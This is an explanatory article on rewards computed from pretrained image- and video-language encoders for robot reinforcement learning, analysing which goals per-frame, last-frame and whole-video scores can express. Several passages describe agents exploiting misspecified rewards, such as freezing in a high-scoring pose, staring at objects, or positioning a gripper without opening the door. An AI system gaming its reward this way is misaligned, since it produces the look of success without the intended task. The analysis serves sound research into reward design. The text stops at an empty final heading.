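# Scoring Whole Videos or Single Frames: Which Goals Each Kind of Learned Reward Can Express

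## How a pretrained network turns pictures or video into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Specifying that reward is often the hardest part of training a robot. In recent years, researchers have computed it using neural networks already trained on captioned pictures or narrated videos to match visual input with words. Such a network compares footage of the robot with a description or demonstration of the task, and the reward measures how closely they match. The network can compare each frame separately or the video of the whole attempt at once, and this choice affects which goals the reward can express.

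### An arm, a drawer and a reward

In one task from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for a single simulated robot arm, the arm has to open a drawer. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark in detail. At each time step, the simulated world is in some state, which includes where the hand is, how far the gripper is open and whether the drawer is shut. The agent's observation is the information it receives about that state. In Meta-World, this is a list of 39 numbers, made up of two successive readings of the positions and orientations of the hand and objects, plus the coordinates of the goal. A camera picture of the same moment would also be an observation, but a poorer one, because the arm may hide the handle and no pixel gives the drawer's position in centimetres.

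The agent responds with an action, which here consists of four numbers, three that shift the hand and one that sets the gripper fingers. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in it.

Each step also brings a reward r, and the agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over the episode:

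G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 128 adds only about 0.28 to the return. Training adjusts the policy only to increase the expected return, so if the reward tracks something slightly different from an open drawer, the agent will learn that instead.

Meta-World's own rewards are handwritten formulas. In the current version, as McLean and colleagues explain, each formula combines several geometric conditions. A typical condition converts the difference between two coordinates into a value that reaches 1 when the condition holds and falls towards 0 when it does not. The designers also required every formula to be a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. By contrast, an earlier version kept a record that the gripper had already closed.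 With the newer formulas, a standard learning algorithm reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million training steps on each.

Hand-written rewards can work well, but 50 tasks took 50 mostly separate formulas, and every one of them reads exact coordinates from the simulator. From here on, "task reward" means a reward computed from the true state in this way. Outside a simulator, the true state is rarely available. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lifting an object off the ground, where the natural reward is the object's height, but a robot with only a camera has no simple way to obtain it. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of Meta-World in particular. Its experiments replace the dense reward, which gives the agent a graded number at every step, with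 a sparse one, which only registers success.

### A shared space for pictures and words

The alternative begins with embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a network turns an image, a video or a text, so that similar things lie close together. The best-known network that does this for pictures and text alike is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. CLIP is an image-text encoder. It has one part for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length, which makes them comparable. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

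cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on their lengths.

At the start of training the two parts know nothing of each other, and a picture of a drawer lies no nearer to the word "drawer" than to anything else. Contrastive training changes that. Each round takes a batch of N images with their N captions, embeds them all, and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, N² values in total. It then adjusts both parts so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N false pairs score lower. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which sets more than a billion false pairings against 32,768 true ones. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and caption j. The penalty for image i is then

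−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling factor that the training also learns. The penalty is small only if the true caption clearly beats the others in the batch. A matching term runs the other way, from each caption to all the images. Radford and colleagues had first tried to make the network predict the words of the caption, and gave that up because picking the right caption from a crowd turned out to be a much cheaper way to learn.

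CLIP's only training signal is which image belongs to which text (*Generative Models*, 2026). This matters for rewards because training pushes the encoder to separate two images only to the extent that their captions differ. If people label photographs of both open and closed drawers "kitchen drawer", nothing in the training pushes the two apart.

A video-language encoder likewise embeds a clip of several frames and a text in one space. Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, trained such encoders on HowTo100M, a collection of more than 100 million clips from narrated how-to videos. Each training clip lasted 3.2 seconds (32 frames) and was paired with at most 16 words of the narration. These pairs are noisy because people may mention a step before or after they do it, and by an earlier estimate about half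 the clips do not match their narration. Miech and colleagues therefore let each clip match any of several narrations from around the same moment. One of their encoders was built on a network called S3D, which processes neighbouring frames together, so its embedding of a clip can in principle depend on motion as well as on what is in view.

After this training, the encoder can supply a reward with its weights frozen. It embeds a task description once, such as "a robot arm opening a drawer", then embeds the pictures or clips the camera records. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The designer doesn't have to write rules about handles or coordinates, and a new task needs only a new sentence. The drawback is that the pretraining didn't tie the score to success at the task. The score measures how well a picture or clip fits the words, so a half-open drawer isn't guaranteed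 to rank above a shut one.

Some researchers train further instead of relying on the pretrained encodings alone. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a small network that learns from existing reward functions to predict dense rewards from pretrained models' encodings. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of adapting an encoder, using the same starting network and data for each. A simple triplet loss, which trains the encoder to place a matching example closer than a mismatching one, beat more complex methods on Meta-World tasks. They conclude that much of the progress credited to training objectives may have come from differences in data and architecture.

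### What to embed, what to compare it with, when to pay

Building a reward from an encoder involves three decisions. The most important for what follows is whether each embedding covers one frame, a short clip, or the whole episode. Let f be an encoder for single images, F an encoder for video, and g the embedding of the goal. The main designs give the following returns for one episode.

| Design | Return for the episode |
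|---|---|
| Per-frame reward | Σₜ γᵗ cos(f(frame t), g) |
| Last-frame reward | γᵀ cos(f(last frame), g) |
| Whole-trajectory reward | γᵀ cos(F(all frames in order), g) |

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2024) scores each frame with CLIP, while Sontakke and colleagues score the video of the whole episode with S3D. Their score differs slightly from the table because it uses the plain product a · b, without dividing by the lengths. Scoring a short clip falls between these two designs, since the clip can show which way the drawer is moving but not what happened a minute ago.

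The next decision is whether g is the embedding of a text, of a picture of the finished task, or of a video in which a person or another robot performs it. Text is the easiest to provide but leaves the most open. For example, "open the drawer" leaves out speed and grip. A goal picture specifies the final arrangement but not how to reach it. A demonstration video specifies nearly everything, which is also a weakness because its embedding captures the demonstrator's hand, the kitchen and the camera angle along with the task.

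These rewards also differ in timing. A per-frame reward is dense, so the agent learns at once whether its last movement helped. A whole-trajectory reward arrives only when the attempt ends, and the learning algorithm must work out from one number which of perhaps a hundred actions were responsible for it. The last-frame reward is equally sparse even though it depends on a single picture, so a reward's timing is separate from how much of the video it uses.

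The policy and the reward can also use different information. In Sontakke and colleagues' experiments, the policy receives the simulator's state, while the reward is computed from pixels. An agent can therefore have all the information it needs to open a drawer slowly and still never learn to, because the reward is the same at any speed.

### What a reward can express and what a model perceives

The final frame is nearly enough to tell whether the goal "open the drawer" has been met. Simulators also use a single state to check this goal. For example, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) uses a cabinet task that counts as done once the drawer's position passes a set value. The final frame doesn't show whether the arm opened the drawer or found it open, but experimenters can ignore this if every episode starts with the drawer shut.

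If the instruction is instead "open it slowly, then close it", the first and final pictures both show a closed drawer, so an arm that never moved would leave the same final picture. Some frames in the middle show the drawer halfway out, but none of them shows whether it was opening or closing, or how fast. Whether adding up many frame scores recovers this missing information is a mathematical question about the form of the reward, and we can answer it without running a network.

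A whole-trajectory reward does not face this obstacle, since it scores all the frames in order. It can still fail if the encoder gives almost the same embedding to a slow opening and a fast one because its training never required it to distinguish them. In that case, the form of the reward can express the goal, but the trained model does not detect the difference. A better encoder may fix this, but no encoder can recover information that a single frame does not contain.

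Some video encoders also ignore the order of frames. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a strong successor to CLIP that handles both images and video. To embed a clip, the model takes eight frames, embeds each separately, and averages the results. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip and its reversal get exactly the same embedding if the same eight frames are used. The model still identifies the right action in 76.9% of the clips in Kinetics-400, a standard test with 400 kinds of human action, without training on that test's labels. A model can therefore do well on Kinetics-400 without using frame order, so a high score is little evidence that it would notice that the drawer opened before it closed.

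The text encoder can also lose the order of events. The one used by Miech and colleagues processes each word separately, then keeps only the highest value any word produced for each of 2,048 features. "Open the drawer then close it" and "close the drawer then open it" contain the same six words, so they must receive identical embeddings. A video therefore gets the same score for either sentence, however well the video encoder captures the order of events. Using a demonstration video instead of a sentence would avoid this particular loss.

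Other losses come from the training data, though the evidence for these is less clear. In *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions*, Thoker, Vandeghen and colleagues (2026) argue that web captions are the bottleneck, because a caption like "a person playing football" names the activity but not how it unfolds. They trained one encoder on five million videos with the original captions and another on the same videos with several richer captions each, then tested how often each encoder's first choice was the video that matched a given text. On DiDeMo, which depends more on temporal understanding, accuracy was 58.9% with the richer captions and 32.7% with the originals. On MSR-VTT, which tests general content, the difference was much smaller, at 38.2% and 34.2%. These results fit their argument, but richer captions also name more objects and places, and the second encoder had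 a slightly different text component, so better temporal understanding may not explain the whole gain.

Training on more video may not be enough to produce a good reward. *LAION-BVD* (2026) reports that the video-language encoder ViCLIP improves when trained on a new, very large open collection of clips, but the tests were naming actions and matching clips to captions, on benchmarks including MSR-VTT. *RoboReward* (January 2026) found that vision-language models' ability to reward robot attempts lagged far behind their abilities with still images or text.

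## What a frame-by-frame score rewards

The best-known per-frame reward is VLM-RM, which Rocamonde and colleagues posted in October 2023 and later researchers have used as their baseline. It uses CLIP without retraining it. Robots had learned from CLIP scores before, but Mahmoudieh and colleagues, who in 2022 were the first to succeed with written task descriptions, had to retrain CLIP's image encoder on a robotics dataset made for the purpose.

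### One sentence per task

The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the rendered scene and its embedding of the task sentence. For the kneeling task, the sentence was "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The embedding of a picture also reflects things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the floor and the colour of the robot. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction. It needs a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene in its ordinary state: "a humanoid robot". Scale all three embeddings to length 1 and call them s (the picture), g (the goal) and b (the baseline). Let L be the line through b and g, and let proj s be the point on that line nearest to s. The corrected reward is

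R(s) = 1 − ½ |α proj s + (1 − α) s − g|²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to 1 − ½|s − g|², which for vectors of length 1 is exactly the cosine similarity. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts, that is, how far the picture has moved from "a humanoid robot" towards "a humanoid robot kneeling". Everything at right angles to that direction drops out. Something relevant may drop out with it, so α is a setting to tune. Whatever its value, the reward still depends on a single picture.

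The first experiments used two toy problems. In one, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, and this worked well. In the other, a car had to climb a hill, and the agent never learned to do it with the simulator's plain drawing. After the experimenters added realistic textures to the car and the hill, the agent succeeded every time for most values of α.

The main experiment trained a simulated humanoid to take up eight poses, for 10 million steps each and without baseline correction. Kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits all reached a success rate of 100%. Standing with hands on hips reached 64%. Standing on one leg and standing with arms crossed stayed at 0%.

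One author judged these attempts by watching 100 episodes per pose and counting each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the episode's 100 steps. The episodes came from whichever saved policy had the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, so the results show what the method can achieve more than how reliably it achieves it.

The failures probably have different causes. The humanoid's feet are round, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like plain standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish such similar postures. The baseline prompt did not fix any of the three failures, and larger values of α made the results worse.

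Even success at kneeling depended on the set-up. The success rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle brought it to 100%. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

### How the method has fared since

Later tests gave more mixed results. In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) tested the same kind of CLIP reward with a different learning algorithm and simulated humanoid. The humanoid trained to stand scored 247 on the simulator's own task reward, compared with 288 for one trained directly on that reward. A majority of 25 paid viewers accepted the humanoid's lotus position and splits but rejected its kneeling and a simulated dog's attempt to stand.

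In another experiment, on ten Meta-World tasks, the agent received a sparse success signal in addition to the CLIP score. Its average success rate was 25%. The arm closed a drawer every time but opened one in 10% of attempts, and it never opened the door.

The reward that Luo and colleagues propose instead also scores one frame at a time by default. It adds noise to the frame and has an image generator predict that noise, once with the task sentence and once without. The reward is high when the sentence changes the prediction a lot and makes it more accurate. This reward averaged 50.6% on the same ten tasks, and viewers accepted both the kneeling and the standing dog. Since both rewards score single frames, much of CLIP's trouble on these tasks must come from what it detects in a frame or how the similarity score uses that information.

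*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows one such failure. An agent rewarded for frame similarity moved its gripper to where it would be after opening a door, but never touched the handle. Because the door was still shut, a more accurate encoder could have detected the failure from a single clear frame.

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach. It scores each frame as 0.7 times its CLIP similarity to the goal sentence minus 0.3 times its similarity to the episode's first frame, which favours frames that look different from the start. It phrases the goal as an end state, "The cabinet drawer is fully open". Given commands such as "Open the drawer", the captioning models that the paper also tested had repeated the goal before the robot had done anything.

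To check the score, they took frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from six successful episodes. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between neighbouring frames, and from the first frame to the last in all six episodes. It rose steadily for an opening drawer but was noisier for a peg going into a hole, because the peg is only about 7 pixels across in the picture CLIP receives. Eighteen steps are a small sample, but the earlier result with crossed arms also suggested that the score handles small visual differences poorly.

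### Why the runner stops

Suppose now that the encoder works well and the task is "a humanoid robot running". A camera follows the robot, so only its posture changes from frame to frame. In this invented example, a stride alternates between two poses. The one with the legs wide apart scores 0.30, and the one with the legs passing each other scores 0.24. Over 100 steps, leaving out the discount factor, a running robot earns

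50 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.24 = 27

A robot that stops with its legs apart and stays there earns

100 × 0.30 = 30

The learning algorithm is working as intended when the robot learns to hold the pose, because training favours the higher return. Leaving the better pose lowers the next step's reward by 0.06, and no later step makes up for it, because no frame scores above 0.30. Getting into the pose reduces the return only slightly, since ten steps at 0.24 followed by ninety at 0.30 total 29.4, compared with 30 for holding it throughout. Discounting doesn't help the runner either, because its reward at each step is never higher than that of the robot that stands still.

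A better encoder would not help either, as long as it scores each frame separately. Running could outscore standing still only if the average score of a stride's frames exceeded the score of its best frame, which is impossible. At best, all the frames score the same and running only ties with standing still.

Turning the score into a yes or no has the same result. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a reward that compares how well the picture matches the goal with how well it matches other possible goals, and gives 1 if the result passes a threshold. If only the better pose passes, the runner would get 50 and the motionless robot 100. If both poses pass, each robot would get 100.

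The argument assumes that the robot can hold the highest-scoring pose. A robot frozen in mid-stride might fall over, and then the highest return would come from a steadier pose or from a shuffle that keeps returning to high-scoring frames. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias towards the single pose that best matches "running". In its tests, image similarity hurt a humanoid's running but helped its balancing.

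A frozen pose doesn't prove that a reward scores single frames, though. Luo, He and colleagues saw a simulated dog strike a pose and hold it when the task was walking. The reward came from ViCLIP, a video-language encoder that received eight frames at a time.

### Distance to a goal picture

A picture of the finished task can replace the sentence. The reward then needs an encoder whose image embeddings get closer to that picture's embedding as the task progresses, which CLIP was not trained to provide. *VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) trains such an encoder on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. It treats the last frame of each video excerpt as the goal and makes the distance between a frame's embedding and the goal's reflect how many steps remain. The distance to the final frame should therefore fall smoothly over a video of someone completing a task.

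Write d(t) for the distance between frame t and the goal picture. The reward at each step is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

r(t) = d(t) − d(t+1)

When the rewards are summed without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, and the return is d(first frame) − d(last frame). If every episode starts from the same frame, this dense reward ranks attempts exactly as a last-frame score would. The runner can be rewarded in the same way, for changes in similarity. Each drop from 0.30 to 0.24 gives a reward of −0.06 and the next step gives +0.06, so the runner's return is at most 0.06 below the motionless robot's. This removes almost all of the incentive to freeze but adds no incentive to run.

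With discounting, the terms only partly cancel. At γ = 0.99 over 100 steps, the last frame has about 37% of the weight, and the frames between the first and last have the other 63%. Arriving early and staying close to the goal therefore again increases the return.

*MineDojo* (2022) reports a similar case in Minecraft. When the reward at every step was the raw match between video and text, agents could learn to stare at an object without moving closer to it. Rewarding the change in the match worked better for tasks with static objects. The encoder takes 16-frame clips as input, so this was not strictly a per-frame score.

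*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to VIP, accepts a goal given as either a picture or a sentence. Its encoder was trained on some 90,000 captioned kitchen clips to place both in one space. The distance from each frame to the goal also tended to fall over the course of robot videos, which the encoder had not been trained on. In one video, a robot puts a hat on a bottle, and the distance rises midway, when the robot lifts the hat higher than it needs to. That extra movement was wasteful, but a necessary movement could cause the same rise if it took the scene further from the goal picture.

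They then used the score to plan a robot's actions from a written goal. The plans succeeded in 29.7% of tests in Meta-World, compared with 18.2% using CLIP. In a simulated kitchen, they succeeded in only 1.3% of tests, compared with none using CLIP. Further training on data from each environment raised the new encoder's success rates to 55.2% in Meta-World and 20.0% in the kitchen.

*Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) tracks such a score past the end of a task. Similarity to the instruction "open cupboard" peaks as the cupboard finishes opening, then declines during the actions that follow. This peak helps locate the action in a long video, but using the score as a per-frame reward would encourage the agent to stop once the cupboard is open.

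### Only the last frame, or only the best

Scoring just the last frame removes the reward for lingering. *PixL2R* (2020) compares two networks trained to judge whether a robot was following an instruction, one from a sequence of frames and the other from the last frame alone. Robots learned about as efficiently with either, because in these tasks the last frame showed how far the robot had got.

A best-frame score instead takes the highest score of the episode as the return. In *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) had drug discovery in mind, where the search needs to find one good molecule and the average quality of the candidates along the way doesn't matter. Because this return is a maximum rather than a sum, they had to derive a new form of the Bellman equation, the recursion many learning algorithms use to estimate future reward.

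*To the Max* (2024) applies best-frame scoring to robots that must reach a goal. If reaching the goal earns the highest reward, a robot can't beat that score by lingering in lower-scoring frames. Outside robotics, *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) describes a best-frame score that rewards a model for text that matches some frame of a video.

The table applies the three scores to the invented runner and adds a robot that spends 90 steps on the floor, scoring 0.10 on each, then holds the better pose for the last 10. The table ignores discounting and the time needed to stand up.

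| Behaviour over 100 steps | Sum of frame scores | Last frame | Best frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 27 | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Holds the better pose | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lies down, then takes up the pose | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last-frame and best-frame scores no longer rank standing still above every kind of running, but only because they leave out most of the episode. They can't distinguish the robot on the floor from the one that held the pose throughout.

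### Where the design fits

Adding up frame scores makes the runner stop, but it is the right method when the goal is to hold still. The success test for the humanoid poses counted the steps spent in the pose, and a sum of frame scores measures nearly the same thing.

A frame-by-frame score also suits goals with a visible end state. If a shut drawer scores 0.20 and an open one 0.30, an agent that opens the drawer after 20 of 100 steps earns a total of 28, and one that takes 60 steps earns 24. The agent therefore earns more by opening the drawer early and leaving it open. This works only if the desired frames score higher than any others the agent can reach.

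The path to the goal may pass through lower-scoring frames if the later reward outweighs the loss. The car in the toy problem is too weak to drive straight up the hill and has to back away first to gain speed, but it could still learn from CLIP scores. Rocamonde and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.9999 for this task, so reward at the summit kept nearly all its weight. They also had the car stay at the goal once it arrived, so nothing it did afterwards could affect the return.

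For goals like these, a score at every step can let an agent learn when it otherwise would not. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained agents on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three camera angles. When the reward was based on distance to a goal picture, the success rate was about 40%. When the agents saw the scene through the same encoder but were rewarded only for success, they solved none of the tasks. An untrained agent almost never completes such a task by chance, and until it does, every attempt gets the same sparse reward. Even before the first success, the distance reward distinguishes a hand that moved towards the kettle from one that moved away.

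A real robot trained to copy about 20 demonstrations folded a towel in two of ten trials. When training gave more weight to the steps the reward rated highly, the robot succeeded in nine of ten.

A dense score can also mislead at every step. When Ma, Sodhani and colleagues gave a planner more computing power to search for high-scoring actions, its success rate rose to 44% with their encoder but often fell with the others. With those, the planner had apparently found more actions that scored well without making progress.

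Luo, He and colleagues point out that no single pose shows a robot has succeeded at walking, so a frame-by-frame score has no goal frame to reward. Rocamonde and colleagues restricted their experiments to goals that a single state can satisfy, and suggested encoding videos instead of images to handle other goals.

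## Kinds of goal that a single frame cannot settle

Some goals that a single frame cannot settle need only two frames to check. Others require every frame in order, and a few depend on facts that no camera records. To help sort these goals, we can compare pairs of videos in which one meets the goal and the other doesn't. If a type of score must give both videos the same value, it cannot express the goal, however good the encoder is.

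### Three tests

In the last-frame test, both videos end on the same picture. For example, one might show an arm opening and closing a drawer, and the other an arm that never moves. A score based only on the last frame is the same for both. Everyday activity also often ends where it began. *Old Is Not False* (2026) reports that in EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of unscripted kitchen videos, people later closed 58% of the cupboards they had opened, 62% of the drawers and 73% of the fridges, mostly within 30 seconds. These figures are rough because the count treats all cupboards in a video as the same cupboard.

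The reordering test compares videos that contain the same frames in a different order. For example, a video of a drawer opening shows it closing when played backwards. Without discounting, the two videos have the same sum of frame scores and the same best frame score. Discounting breaks the tie but doesn't help. If open drawers score higher, the closing video earns more because its open frames come first.

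In the timing test, two videos show the same frames in the same order, but one pauses or runs at a different speed. A sum of frame scores changes with timing because a frame that lasts longer counts for more, but a video encoder may fail to detect the difference. ViCLIP receives only eight evenly spaced frames, as Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues note in *ViSTa Dataset* (2024). If a drawer takes two seconds to open in one clip and ten in another, and each clip starts and stops with the movement, the eight frames can be identical.

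For many goals, timing should not matter. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a demonstration in which a robot arm pauses for a long time before picking up a stick and using it to push a bottle. A learner has no reason to copy the pause, so the researchers treat two videos as matching if one goes through all the other's subgoals in the same order, at any pace.

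Researchers who test video models build pairs in much the same way. For *TempCompass*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) reversed videos to change the direction of a movement and joined two videos in either order to change the sequence of events. To test speed, they put a faster or slower copy in the same picture as the original, one above the other.

### Labels written to need motion

Something-Something, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, has many real examples of such goals. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes 108,499 clips with 174 labels, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]". Crowd workers received a label, chose an object and filmed themselves carrying out the action.

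Goyal and colleagues worried that a network could guess the action from the object or the position of a hand in one frame. They therefore offered workers the labels in groups of similar actions and encouraged them to film several actions from a group with the same object. For example, one group includes plugging something in and plugging it in but pulling it right out again. Many groups also include pretending to do the action.

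Even so, people can recognize many of these actions without knowing the order of the frames. Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Only Time Can Tell*. They shuffled the frames of each video and showed them alternately on the left and right of the screen, so that viewers saw no apparent motion. Viewers chose the action from a short list of similar ones. A Something-Something label generally counted as needing order only if viewers did well on the original videos and their accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points on the shuffled ones. Only 18 labels qualified, including covering something, uncovering something and moving two objects apart.

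That threshold is strict, so other labels may depend on order to a lesser degree. The lists also overlap, since lifting one end of an object and letting it drop appears both here and among the actions viewers can recognize after shuffling. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a goal by its verb. Pouring and poking are both movements, but viewers could recognize "poking something so that it falls over" from shuffled frames, because seeing the object both upright and on its side leaves little doubt about what happened.

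### States to reach and states to hold

Some goals have a visible end state, such as knocking something over or putting a bottle upright on the table, which Something-Something distinguishes from laying it on its side. Two videos with the same last frame either both meet such a goal or both miss it, so scoring the last frame is enough. Reordering a video's frames matters only if it changes which frame comes last.

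Holding a state is a different kind of goal because it depends on the whole episode, though not on the order of the frames. The robot described earlier, which lay on the floor for 90 steps, ends on the same frame as the one that held the pose throughout, but summing the frame scores distinguishes them.

A goal that can be judged from single frames may still require the robot to move. When Luo and colleagues tested MVR, they classed balancing, standing and sitting as static postures, and running, walking, climbing stairs and walking over slopes as dynamic motions. A balancing robot may have to correct itself constantly, but a viewer can judge each frame by whether the robot is still upright.

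### Changes with a direction

Opening and closing a drawer can produce exactly the same frames. In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) collected such pairs of opposite actions, including folding and unfolding paper and moving towards or away from an object, from three video datasets. They then trained simple classifiers on the output of an image encoder to tell the two actions in each pair apart.

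On the Something-Something pairs, one frame from either end of the video worked reasonably well because it sometimes showed the start or end state. Using more frames worked considerably better. Averaging the frames' encodings did noticeably worse than keeping them in sequence.

The last frame often shows which way an object moved if its starting point is known, as with a drawer that always starts shut. But if the goal is "push the cup to the right" and the cup can start anywhere, a last frame with the cup in the middle of the table doesn't show whether it moved right, while the first and last frames together do.

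In practice, two frames are often enough. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RTime-QA*, asked the same questions about videos and their reversals, with a different correct answer for each direction. They then looked for questions that were hard to answer from the first and last frames alone, and kept 428 of 8,420. That number probably underestimates how many need the middle of the video, since they also dropped questions that a model could answer from a one-sentence description of the event. Some of the wrong answers shared the event's start and end but described a different middle, so a viewer who compared only the first and last frames could not rule them out.

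A short clip shows which way a drawer is moving. But if clip scores are added up, and opening the drawer is rewarded while closing it carries no penalty, the agent gets the highest total by opening the drawer again and again. The designer can make the penalty for closing equal to the reward for opening, but then the total depends only on the start and the finish, as with rewards for getting closer to a goal picture.

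### Repeated motions

Walking and stirring have no end state. A walking robot and one frozen in mid-stride can end on the same frame, and the sum of frame scores will be higher for the frozen robot or at best equal for the two.

Playing the video backwards is a poor test for goals such as stirring or doing push-ups, because the reversed video still shows the same action. *DisMo* (2025) presents a video model whose encodings separated forward and reversed videos of an irreversible action, such as diving into a pool, but not of push-ups. Liu, Jin and colleagues left periodic and back-and-forth motions out of their questions because these have no distinct stages in a fixed order.

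A score has to detect that the pose keeps changing in the right rhythm. A short clip can show this if it covers enough of a stride. A video of the whole episode contains the same information, but the encoder may not receive it. Suppose the invented runner from earlier changes pose at every step and the encoder takes every twelfth frame. All the frames it receives then show the same pose. If the camera follows the robot, they look the same as frames of a robot that never moved.

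If the camera instead stays still and the task is "run to the far wall", the last frame shows whether the robot got there. This turns the motion into an end-state goal, although a robot that crawled to the wall would also meet that goal.

### Subtasks in a fixed order

Suppose a robot has to open and shut the top drawer, then do the same with the bottom one. Doing the bottom drawer first can produce the same frames in a different order, including the same last frame. Neither a last-frame score nor an undiscounted sum of frame scores can distinguish the two attempts. Scoring clips that each cover one drawer doesn't help either, because no clip shows which drawer came first. A score for the whole video can distinguish them if it depends on the order of the frames.

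Instructions containing the word "then" don't always pose this problem. Wybitul and colleagues built a dataset of more than 4,000 videos to test whether models can judge tasks with several steps. Some of its problems use the same actions in different orders. In one video, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks up the fork. In another, they pick up the fork, put it back and turn the water on. The fork ends up in the hand in the first video and in the sink in the second, so the last frame alone could be enough to tell them apart.

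The descriptions in other problems in the dataset also differ in which objects or actions appear. CLIP often chose the right description for these videos even though Wybitul and colleagues averaged its frame embeddings, which discards their order. A model can therefore choose the right description of a sequence without using the order of its steps.

### Ways of doing something

Two robots carry a cup to the same shelf, but one swings it over a laptop on the way. The last frames of the two videos match, yet a sum of frame scores can still separate the attempts, because the designer can heavily penalize any frame that shows the cup above the laptop. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Avoiding the laptop, like other goals of the form "without crossing a line", is therefore a goal about the process that single-frame scores can express, as long as every frame is scored.

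If each part of a required route looks different from the alternatives, individual frames can show which route a robot took, regardless of their order. Order matters when the route is a loop, because going round a table clockwise or anticlockwise can take the robot through the same positions.

Opening a drawer slowly is a harder goal to express with single-frame scores. Suppose a shut drawer scores 0, a half-open one h and an open one 1. If h is below 1, the sum of the frame scores is highest when the drawer passes through the middle quickly. If h is above 1, the sum is highest when the drawer stops halfway and stays there. If h equals 1, the agent gains nothing by moving slowly from halfway to fully open. So no choice of h makes a slow and complete opening the best outcome. Scoring short clips avoids this difficulty because fast and slow movements look different within a clip.

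Speed also shows that a goal can require several frames without requiring them in order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) tested three families of generative video-language models, including Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, on the *TempCompass* questions. On questions about speed, Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL were each 11 percentage points more accurate with the full video than with a single frame. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by only 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 point for Qwen3-VL. On questions about the order of events, shuffling lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for both.

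"Gently" can refer to speed, force or result. Something-Something has separate labels for poking an object so lightly that it hardly moves, so that it moves slightly and so that it falls over. A viewer can tell these apart by comparing the object's position before and after, although they sound like three degrees of force. The dataset's labels for things that fall "like a rock" and "like a feather or paper" describe the fall itself, and the object's final position doesn't distinguish them because both kinds of object end up on the floor.

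### Counts and durations

For an exact amount, a pair of videos isn't enough. A score has to place the right amount above both too little and too much. Suppose a microwave should run for 30 steps of a 100-step episode. Let a be the score of a frame in which it is running and b the score of any other frame. If it runs for n steps, the undiscounted return is

n·a + (100 − n)·b = 100b + n(a − b)

The return is linear in n, so it is highest when the microwave never runs or runs for the whole episode, unless a equals b, in which case n makes no difference. This means 30 is never the only best value of n. The same holds for knocking three times on a door if every knock adds the same amount to the sum.

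Sometimes a single frame can show how many times an action happened or how long it lasted. The Something-Something dataset has a label for stacking a given number of objects, and the last frame shows how many are in the finished stack. A microwave timer or the colour of a slice of toast can likewise show how much time has passed. Without such a visible record, the score must cover the whole period, and the encoder must receive frames often enough to catch every repetition of an action, such as a knock.

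### Processes that leave no visible trace

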